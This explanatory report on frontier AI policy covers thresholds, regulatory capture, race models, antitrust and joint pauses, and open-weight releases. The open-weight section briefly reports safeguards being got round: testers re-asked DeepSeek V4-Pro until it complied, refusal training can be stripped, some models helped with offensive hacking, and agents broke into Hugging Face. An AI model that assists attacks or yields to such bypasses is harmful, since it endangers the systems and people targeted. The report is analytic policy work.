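| Earlier rule | Closest frontier rule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| French labour law (Aghion and colleagues) | Duties above a compute threshold | Labour costs rise with the workforce; reporting costs rise little as a developer grows |
| US drug approval (Peltzman; Philipson and colleagues) | Approval before release | Drug trials have established methods, and companies can withdraw a bad drug |
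| EU privacy law (Janßen and colleagues; INFORMS) | Broad duties under the EU AI Act | Privacy law binds almost every firm with customers' data; frontier duties bind a few developers |
| Environmental rules (Cohen and Tubb) | Binding safety standards | Inspectors can measure emissions more easily than catastrophic risk |

The finding on approval delays applies best to frontier developers, because a company's size does not help it when it needs an official's permission. The frontier laws passed in California, New York and Illinois require no such permission, but proposals such as the MONITOR Act would. The findings on small firms apply least. A three-person start-up may abandon an app because it cannot afford a data protection officer, but having to publish a safety framework will not make a developer that spends billions of dollars on computing abandon a model.

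The number of frontier developers a rule covers is a poor guide to how much innovation it delays, because thousands of businesses build products on those developers' models. If one developer has to wait a month to release a new model, all the businesses that planned to use it wait too. The GDPR, by contrast, affected app developers one at a time, so a firm that complied quickly did not have to wait for the others.

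Economists will also find it hard to measure the effect of a frontier law. Aghion and colleagues could detect the drop in innovation just below 50 employees only because they had data on more than 180,000 firms. In a group of seven developers, one resignation or one failed training run could affect progress more than the law does. SB 53 covers all the leading American developers, so there is no similar group outside the law to compare them with. The app study had the same problem.

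### Why steady progress proves little

The best AI models kept improving throughout 2026, the first year SB 53 was in effect. This counts against predictions that a disclosure law would halt frontier research, but it doesn't rule out a moderate slowdown, because nobody knows how fast the models would have improved without the law. If the law had lengthened the doubling time of some measure of capability from 120 days to 126, developers would be about 16 days behind after 11 months, a delay that would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary gaps between releases. Small losses can still add up. An economy that grows by 1.6% a year instead of 1.7%, as in the estimate for France, will be about 5% smaller after 50 years.

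SB 53 has also had little time to affect innovation. Developers had planned and paid for many 2026 models before it took effect. Aghion and colleagues allow two years for a change in a firm's market to affect its patents, and Peltzman assumed a similar lag for drugs. Frontier developers work faster than that, but founders and investors may take years to change their plans.

Other factors probably affected the pace of AI much more than California's SB 53 did. Companies were spending far more on computing, which would have sped up progress with or without the law. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face breach slowed it. If capabilities had stalled in the autumn of 2026, critics might have blamed SB 53 for a delay that began with a security failure.

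SB 53 imposes neither approval requirements nor binding standards, so even if it turns out to have slowed innovation very little, that would not show that those measures would do the same. Some of its requirements also cover what the largest developers were already doing. Tests of the best models don't measure other kinds of innovation, such as the work of a start-up that decided not to train a large model.

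Researchers could look for more direct evidence of regulation's effect on innovation. If several companies trained models with just under 10^26 operations, that would suggest they were avoiding the threshold, as French firms do at 50 employees. Comparing the gap between models' US and EU release dates before and after August 2025 would help show whether the AI Act delays frontier models, if researchers could separate its effect from that of privacy and competition law. Companies could also publish how many hours their staff spend on each law, which would replace guesses like the earlier one of 50 employees with figures outsiders could check.

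## Who should be covered, and whether rules protect large companies

A duty that costs every developer the same amount takes the largest share of the smallest developers' budgets. Suppose a law requires tests, audits and legal work that cost each developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of a $10 billion budget and 20% of a $50 million one. The large company could pay without changing its plans, but the small one would have to raise $60 million instead of $50 million to do the same research. If its investors refused, the law would have removed a competitor.

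Legislators try to keep rules from favoring large companies by exempting developers below a threshold, which they can base on training compute, revenue, research spending or a model's measured capabilities. But the threshold can also exempt a small company that develops a dangerous model.

### Why compute thresholds wear out

Training compute served as a proxy for capability and also seemed to track a developer's wealth. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high compute threshold automatically exempts small developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators could track chips and energy to see who was building larger models, and could roughly predict those models' capabilities.

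Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, a capability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take about 7 × 10^25 next year, below the American threshold. In three years it would take about 7 × 10^24, below the European one. The law would then no longer cover an equally dangerous model.

Cheaper computing has the opposite effect, because it lets more developers exceed the threshold. Sexton cites a projection of 239 models above 10^26 operations by 2030, up from a handful in 2025. Many of those models will be ordinary by then. A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones.

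A threshold based on training compute ignores how long a model runs when answering a question. OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, were an early example of why this is a problem. OpenAI trained them to reason through a question before answering, and they did better the longer they ran. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below 10^26 operations, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

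They also find training compute hard to define. A developer may restart a failed run, or use one model to generate training data for another, and a legislature has to decide whether to count the compute these use. If two states decide differently, a model could be covered in one and exempt in the other.

The law can account for some of this. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold to reflect improvements in algorithms and hardware, whereas California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

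### Revenue, spending and capability

Revenue is a better guide than compute to whether a company can afford to comply. SB 53 uses both, and reserves its fullest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors and still have almost no revenue because it has nothing to sell. A threshold based on research spending would cover that laboratory. It would also cover a company that spent heavily and achieved little, which would waste the regulator's time but is a fairly minor mistake.

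Measured capability is closest to what legislators worry about. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on capabilities and update it as models change. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts still dispute which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them, especially while a model is in training. A company that falls under the law only if it finds a dangerous capability also has a reason not to look for one. Government testing would reduce that incentive, but officials cannot test every model, so they would still need a simple measure, such as compute or spending, to choose which to test.

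### Regulating the company instead of the model

In a paper the Carnegie Endowment published in July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying frontier rules to companies. Their sample definition covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

They mainly argue that many risks come from how a company behaves and not from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security systems. It might also create a danger by combining a model that can act on its own but knows little about pathogens with a weaker model that has that knowledge. Rules about individual models could miss all of these risks.

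They compare frontier developers to banks. What a drug's maker does after the drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make it riskier, so regulators can approve it as a product. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. The Hugging Face breach fits this comparison fairly well, since it began in an internal test and OpenAI had missed earlier warnings.

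A company might try to avoid coverage by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Banking regulators already deal with this by treating companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect such attempts to be obvious in an industry with so few firms.

The $1 billion threshold would exempt a developer with a $30 million budget, even if better algorithms let it train a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate once developers behind the frontier have such capabilities, and say they have no very good answer for the companies it leaves out. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. A legislature could also let officials designate a dangerous model for coverage whatever its developer's size, but somebody would first have to discover the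 danger, and an exempt company has no duty to look for it.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act classifies developers by compute, revenue and AI development spending. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan, a frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It is "large" if it also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion, and "very large" if it has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion. Revenue and spending are both totals for the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. Spending $1 billion over three years averages about $333 million a year, so this bill would cover much smaller companies than Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition would.

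The table applies the tiers to three invented companies. Outsiders often do not know how much compute a developer has used, so the compute column is mostly guesswork.

| Invented company | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | Largest training run | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US laboratory | $40 billion | $60 billion | Unknown, probably above 10^26 | Very large |
| Mid-sized open-weight developer | $300 million | $1.5 billion | Unknown | Large if above 10^26, otherwise none |
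| Start-up | $5 million | $40 million | Unknown, probably below 10^26 | Probably none |

The leading laboratory would have every duty in the bill, including continual assessment by an IVO. The mid-sized developer would need a safety framework and an annual audit, but not an IVO, if its largest run exceeded 10^26 operations. If its largest run used 9 × 10^25 operations, it would have no duties under the bill.

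The start-up might unintentionally become a frontier developer if it heavily retrained somebody else's published model, because the bill counts the original training run together with any "substantial modification". The bill's new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to define "substantial". Even if the definition covered it, the start-up would only have to publish a report on each new model, notify the government of serious incidents and obey any emergency order.

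A more worrying gap is that the higher tiers require both revenue and spending. A laboratory that spent $5 billion but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, where neither a framework nor an audit is compulsory. Legislators could close the gap by letting spending alone qualify a laboratory for the higher tiers.

The official could also raise the thresholds by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Raising them would protect smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous, Congress would probably have to amend the law.

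### Who gains from regulation

Critics suspect that large developers want regulation because it would keep out competitors. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators are shaped to serve the regulated industry or its largest firms. In September 2026, after Amodei called for slower AI development and for permission to coordinate the slowdown with rivals, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic's *Les géants de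 l’IA veulent ralentir*.

Anthropic and OpenAI have supported several binding rules, including the compulsory audits in Illinois. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that both companies' leaders called for tighter rules again on 30 November and cited their own recent pauses. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has instead argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models, because customers will not buy dangerous products. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the incumbents of trying to shape regulation in their favour. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, wants the law not to regulate development.

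Nearly everyone in this debate favours rules that would suit their own business, so a company's motive is weak evidence about whether a rule is good. Asking what the rule would do to competitors is more useful.

The usual reply to the charge of regulatory capture is that a law with high thresholds mainly burdens the companies that asked for it. Such a law does largely spare start-ups. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic will have to pay for the Illinois audits, while a three-person company will not. But a market leader's most serious competitor is usually the next-largest developer, which may fall just above the threshold. If audits and paperwork cost each developer $10 million a year, the mid-sized developer in the table would spend 2% of its annual AI budget on them, while the leading laboratory would spend 0.05%.

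A company's existing practices can increase the advantage. If a law required $10 million a year of audits, a company that already spends $8 million a year on them would pay only $2 million more, while a rival of the same size that had done nothing would pay the full $10 million. Supporters of the law could fairly answer that it only takes away what the rival was saving by being careless. The advantage is harder to defend if the law copies one company's methods when other methods work just as well.

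Requiring approval before release poses the greatest risk to competition of the proposals so far. An incumbent can keep selling its approved model while it waits for permission to release the next one, but a newcomer has nothing to sell until its first model is approved. A disclosure duty that takes 2% of a challenger's budget seems unlikely to determine which company succeeds, because computing costs far more.

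Companies can also capture regulation by weakening it. Industry opposition helped remove mandatory audits from the California and New York laws, which is clearer evidence of company influence than any barrier to entry those laws have created. A legislature that rejects a rule because one large company supports it may be doing what other large companies want.

### Whether more competitors make the race riskier

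A developer may also support regulation because it wants to stop racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. When more companies share the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. In Gan's model, too, a company with more rivals needs a larger safety gain to accept a delay.

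When more than a certain number of companies compete, they keep racing to build AGI even though building it has a negative expected value for them. For example, suppose AGI would earn the winner $100 billion if it went well, but there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that costs every company $300 billion. On average, the winner would lose $20 billion and each loser $90 billion. All of them would be better off if nobody built AGI, but a company that expects a rival to build it would rather build it first.

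Bueno de Mesquita says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that AI companies' support for common rules need not come from public-minded restraint. Such rules might still serve the public, so self-interest alone does not establish regulatory capture.

The model implies a trade-off for competition policy, because having fewer companies would make the race safer but would also raise prices and give the remaining companies more political power. Dziuda suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. This is a clear example of what critics of regulatory capture fear. A less restrictive option in the model is a publicly funded project that puts safety first, which could also lead private companies to be more careful.

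Limits on computing power do not always help either. When there are few enough companies that AGI is worth achieving, giving each of them more resources makes a catastrophe less likely, because they spend some of the extra on safety. With more companies than that, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. Which case applies to the real industry depends on the chance of catastrophe, which has not been measured.

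Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues instead that the pressure to release new models has given companies powerful incentives to build better tools for alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. That is plausible for faults that customers notice, as in Tsoy's model, but less so for rare catastrophes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that a company's position also matters, because those who fell behind in the experiment tended to take more risks. The finding is from an exploratory analysis of a short, simplified race, and the experiment did not vary the number of rivals.

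Concern about a race to AGI is not a strong argument against exempting small companies. A start-up that builds bookkeeping software on another company's model cannot win that race, so its survival should not make the leading developers hurry. An exemption would make the race worse only if it helped a new company get close enough to the frontier to compete with them.

### When rivals agree to slow down

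If too many companies are racing, they could agree to slow down. In the US, such an agreement might break the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but they condemn some kinds outright. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit production without this weighing, and that a joint pause looks very much like such an agreement.

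The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. If each company decides for itself to pause, under public pressure, there is no agreement for a court to condemn. If the companies sign a contract to stop work whenever a model fails a safety test, the risk is high. Between these two options, each company could contract separately with the same auditor, which would run the tests and tell all of them when to pause. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend than a joint contract, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. The terms that would make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also be evidence that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

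Safety may not be an accepted defence. In a 1978 case, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of their work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might treat a catastrophic risk to outsiders differently, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. If a pause cost ten million subscribers $5 a month each for six months, they would lose $300 million and could claim $900 million.

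On 18 September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement on 12 September, when the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Public agreement with an essay is weaker evidence than a signed contract, but the suit shows that a call for restraint can quickly lead to a claim for damages.

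Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

Several current and former officials think existing law is flexible enough to allow cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 government statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Developers could probably share warnings about dangerous model behaviour on similar terms. But the statement does not settle whether they may agree on release dates or the pace of development, as a joint slowdown requires. An older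 law on joint research gives only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

Competition law can also stop companies from colluding to limit safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on technology to reduce emissions, they agreed not to do better than the law required. The signatories of the White House Accord, who plan to meet regularly to set standards, could face a similar problem if they treated a minimum standard as a maximum.

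Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but thinks one is unlikely soon. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop work when a model reached a specified danger level, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring with its rivals. Congress would also decide how strict the limit was and whom it covered. Under a broad exemption, the largest developers could decide both privately, and they might choose terms that slowed a challenger more than themselves.

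## Open-weight models

Most of the rules described so far are written for developers that can still change or withdraw a model after release. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies. But publication lets outsiders study the model closely, host it cheaply, and keep using it whatever its developer later decides.

### What a developer can no longer do

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests with separate filters, ban users, and fix a safeguard when someone gets around it. It can do none of this for a copy running in someone else's data centre. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, describes the loss of these options as permanent. The main safeguard left is refusal training, which teaches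 a model to decline harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo it easily.

Many attackers would not need to go that far. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, helped with offensive hacking without objection when AISI and CAISI jointly tested it, according to The Decoder. A security consultant quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around the limits on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

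Keeping weights private does not guarantee safety, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's closed models. But OpenAI could shut those agents down once it understood what they were doing. If an unknown person had been running them on downloaded weights, someone would have had to find that person before shutting them down.

### What openness gives

Some safety research requires the weights, because researchers need to examine the calculations inside a model as well as its answers. AISI has a team that does this work. Open weights also let a hospital adapt a model to its own tasks and run it on its own machines, so that patient records never leave the building. The developer cannot change or retire the hospital's copy.

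Open weights lower prices because any company with servers can offer the same model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. One long run of AISI's hacking tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cheap models also reduce costs for criminals. Openness probably explains only part of the price difference, since the think tank also says that Chinese developers benefit from state subsidies, and V4-Pro was weaker than Opus on those tests.

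On 12 June 2026, the US government barred non-US citizens from Mythos and Fable, which made independence from a few suppliers a practical concern. It could not have removed an open model from computers abroad in the same way. Companies that build on Chinese models can keep the weights they already have, but they may not get better ones, because China proposed export controls in October. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the criteria include more than 10^26 training operations, at least two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten best models. What counts as exporting a model is less clear than what counts as exporting a metal, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

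Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. One critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

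### The marginal-risk test

A dangerous answer from an open model matters less if the same answer is already easy to find. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore propose judging open models by their marginal risk, the danger they add to that of closed models and older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their test:

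1. Specify the threat, such as a criminal who wants to break into browsers.
2. Work out how large that risk is without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of how much open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

In 2024 there was too little research to settle the question for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues also found that earlier studies disagreed partly because each covered only some of these steps and made different assumptions.

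The estimated effect of releasing an open model can depend on what the model is compared with. If the developer of the best closed model screens its customers, an open model that is no more capable may still add a great deal to what a criminal can do. Comparing each release only with the previous open model misses the cumulative increase. If every release is 10% more capable than the last, no single one adds much, but eight of them more than double the capability available to everyone.

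### A cyber case: attacks before the update

Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in the open, so the code for a security fix can become public before users receive the update. An attacker who works out the flaw from the fix can attack browsers that haven't been updated. This used to require scarce experts in reverse engineering, according to Anthropic.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The victim would have to click only once.

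A closed model could already do similar work. In a test by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. Anthropic's public models could also build some with their safeguards turned off. Ordinary customers cannot turn those safeguards off, but anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its safeguards. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to add a real risk compared with what most criminals could use before. The size of that risk depends on how many criminals would otherwise have hired an expert or tricked a closed model into helping.

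There is also some evidence of real attacks. Researchers at the firm Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This shows that attackers choose such tools, but not that the attack would have failed without them.

The fifth step is fairly encouraging for Firefox, because Mozilla can shorten the time between publishing a fix and sending it to users. That would also protect users from human experts. The outlook is worse for equipment that owners rarely update.

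### A biological case: help with a pathogen

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AI models now outperform PhD-level experts in chemistry and biology at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols, and troubleshooting laboratory work. It puts the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. If biology follows that pattern, open models will offer similar help within a year of closed ones, and users will be able to remove any refusals. Someone with little laboratory training could then use that help to try to make a dangerous virus.

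This evidence is more indirect than the Firefox exploits. A working exploit demonstrates most of an attack, whereas a novice with a correct answer about a virus still faces the practical obstacles and order screening that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on. A better test would give novices the same harmless laboratory task, let half of them use an unrestricted open model and the other half only the internet, and compare how many in each group succeeded.

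If the open model did add to the danger, defending against it would be harder than in the cyber case, because a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a browser update. Even a small addition can therefore justify caution. If a release raised the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a million people by 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be 100 lives for each year the model still made that difference. Nobody knows whether 1 in 10,000 is close to the truth.

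### How far open models trail

The lag between open and closed models determines how long society has to prepare. Epoch AI estimates this lag from an index that combines many tests into one score. AISI measured it for hacking, on short tasks and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into step by step.

| Measurement | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability, October 2025 | About 3 months on average |
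| Epoch AI, general capability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, hacking, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index, GLM-5.3 (October 2026) | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's figures show the gap in hacking narrowing between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch's show the general gap widening slightly. Epoch's later figure for hacking suggests the narrowing may not have continued, but the two groups used different tests, so their results are only roughly comparable. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

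The lag also varies by skill. Axios reported that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known weaknesses but trailed both at exploiting them. The lag can also change suddenly even if its average is stable. Closed models improved unusually fast at hacking in April 2026, and AISI does not claim to know whether open models will repeat that jump.

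Mozilla's work on Firefox shows what defenders can do with the time. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity, and Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Mozilla said that, with access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*).

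Few defenders work that quickly. If a closed model finds a flaw in hospital software in January and open models can find it by July, a hospital that installs a fix by June is protected before attackers who rely on open models can find the flaw, but one that updates every December is exposed for five months. The lag helps only defenders who can use the closed models, so the American restrictions of June 2026 gave hospitals abroad less time to prepare.

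An attacker who has to rent servers still depends on a company that could notice the misuse. That protection also fades as smaller models improve. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Why sharing findings could end the race

Openness could also affect the pace of AI development. In Gan's racing model, companies develop AI too fast because a head start helps them win the prize and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan finds that both causes disappear if every company publishes its capability findings at once.

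If all companies work from the same findings, extra research by one moves them all forward, so nobody gains a lead. Sharing findings also removes the incentive to ignore the shared danger. With private findings, extra research might bring one of three companies to its goal three months sooner, while adding a third of the danger that all three would add by speeding up together. With shared findings, the same research adds the same danger but brings everyone forward by only one month. The company then gets a third of the benefit for a third of the danger, which is the same trade-off the whole industry faces, so it slows to the pace that a common rule would set. If only the reward for getting ahead disappeared and the incentive to ignore the danger remained, companies would spend 0.33% of compute on capability research, compared with 0.06% under the common rule.

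Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this:

- Companies publish late. With a four-month delay, a company keeps a four-month head start, which in Gan's baseline raises its odds against a rival by 35%.
- They keep some research private, and so still have a reason to speed up.
- Foreign rivals can read published findings, and the model leaves them out.

The result concerns findings, meaning knowledge of how to build a stronger model, rather than the weights of a finished model. A competitor with the weights can run the model, retrain it and learn something from its design, but may still not know what data and methods produced it. A developer can therefore publish an older model's weights and keep its lead. It could also publish its findings and keep the weights private. This would preserve the model's safeguards, but a group with enough computing power could use the findings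 to build its own model.

Gan's result therefore only weakly supports open-weight releases. The danger in Gan's model is also loss of control, so the calculation leaves out criminals who would use a published AI model.

### How the law treats open releases

The EU's AI Act gives open models a limited exemption. If a developer releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use, Article 53 excuses it from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

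Many leading open models have stayed below that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations to train. If the European Commission designated such a model for its capabilities after its weights were published, the developer would have to assess the risks of a model it could no longer withdraw.

CSIS notes that the shutdown duty in California's vetoed SB 1047 extended to derivatives, meaning copies and modified versions. The final text limited the duty to those the developer controlled. Legislators had little choice, because requiring developers to shut down every copy would have amounted to a ban on publishing weights. But the narrower duty gave no protection against copies on other people's computers. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains a shutdown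 duty.

SB 53, the law California did pass, has no exemption for open weights. It counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available for others to use, modify or copy, so a developer that publishes a frontier model's weights must also publish the law's risk report. Some other duties apply less after release, because large developers must describe how they secure only *unreleased* weights, and a company cannot report incidents on computers it cannot monitor. The New York and Illinois laws have a similar structure. However, none of the four models above would be covered at the US threshold of 10^26 operations, since even the largest used about a seventeenth of that.

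Federal measures have similar gaps. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary testing framework does not cover open models. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act might stop American companies from hosting a dangerous model, but copies already downloaded would remain. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after a model is published if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

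### What can be done before publication

A blanket ban would give up all the benefits of openness. Anthropic, which sells closed models, joined Nvidia in opposing such bans in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The milder options all apply before the weights are public.

Z.ai tried a staged release with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during training. The company gave selected security partners access and held back the weights for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to stay registered while they use the companies' most capable hacking models.

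A two-week stage limits openness very little. Judging by Mozilla's experience, it is long enough to find many flaws but far too short for most organisations to install the fixes. A six-month stage would help defenders more, but researchers and start-ups outside the chosen group would have to wait, and a competitor might publish an equally capable model first. After the last stage, the developer has no more control over the model than if it had published it immediately.

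Testing before publication can stop the release of a model that is clearly too dangerous, if testers remove the safeguards and retrain the model as an attacker would. Even then, they can miss capabilities that others will develop from it. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, but Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation tests through further training alone. Evaluators testing GLM-5.2 in June would have had to predict the gains Z.ai made by August.

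The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends re-evaluating models after certain events. Once a model's weights are public, though, a bad result can only warn defenders and inform decisions about the next model. The framework reserves its most intensive testing for open models more capable than the best closed ones. That keeps costs low for small developers, but open models are several months behind, so very few would receive this testing. GLM-5.3 could build Firefox exploits even though it was not the most capable model overall.

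Requiring a model to pass a government test before publication would be a form of licensing, and American courts might have to decide whether model weights are speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers this unclear but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. Examples would be deadlines for officials and a quick appeal to a judge, which would also limit how long a harmless model had to wait.

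Exempting models below a danger threshold restricts openness the least, since most university projects and small models could be released without review. A compute threshold would be simple to apply but would exempt models like those in Epoch's list regardless of their capabilities. A threshold based on marginal risk matches the danger more closely, but someone has to test a model to know whether it qualifies. Regulators could keep the baseline for measuring marginal risk fixed for a year or two, so that a series of small increases in risk would not go unnoticed.

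The Manhattan Institute suggests making the lag useful by giving American developers the antitrust exemption they want if they publish capable open versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. If these were older models, the developers would have months of experience with real misuse before they gave up control, which no laboratory test can provide. Users would get a weaker model than the best closed one, and developers still could not recall a model if releasing it proved to be a mistake.

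## Differing state laws and competition from abroad

A rule in one place can raise costs or shift development somewhere else. Many technology companies object that developers in the US could soon face 50 different sets of state rules. Some companies and officials also argue that any American rules, state or federal, would help China take the lead in AI.

### One national standard or many testing grounds

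A frontier developer normally releases the same model nationwide, so a duty that California imposes affects customers in Texas, who have no vote in California. The White House used this argument in a March 2026 legislative framework. The framework called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" and opposed letting states regulate it, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

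Companies also object to the cost of compliance. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, among others, according to CFO Dive. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers warned at a Washington panel on 1 December 2026 that states might define AI products differently and that small businesses might leave states where compliance was too hard.

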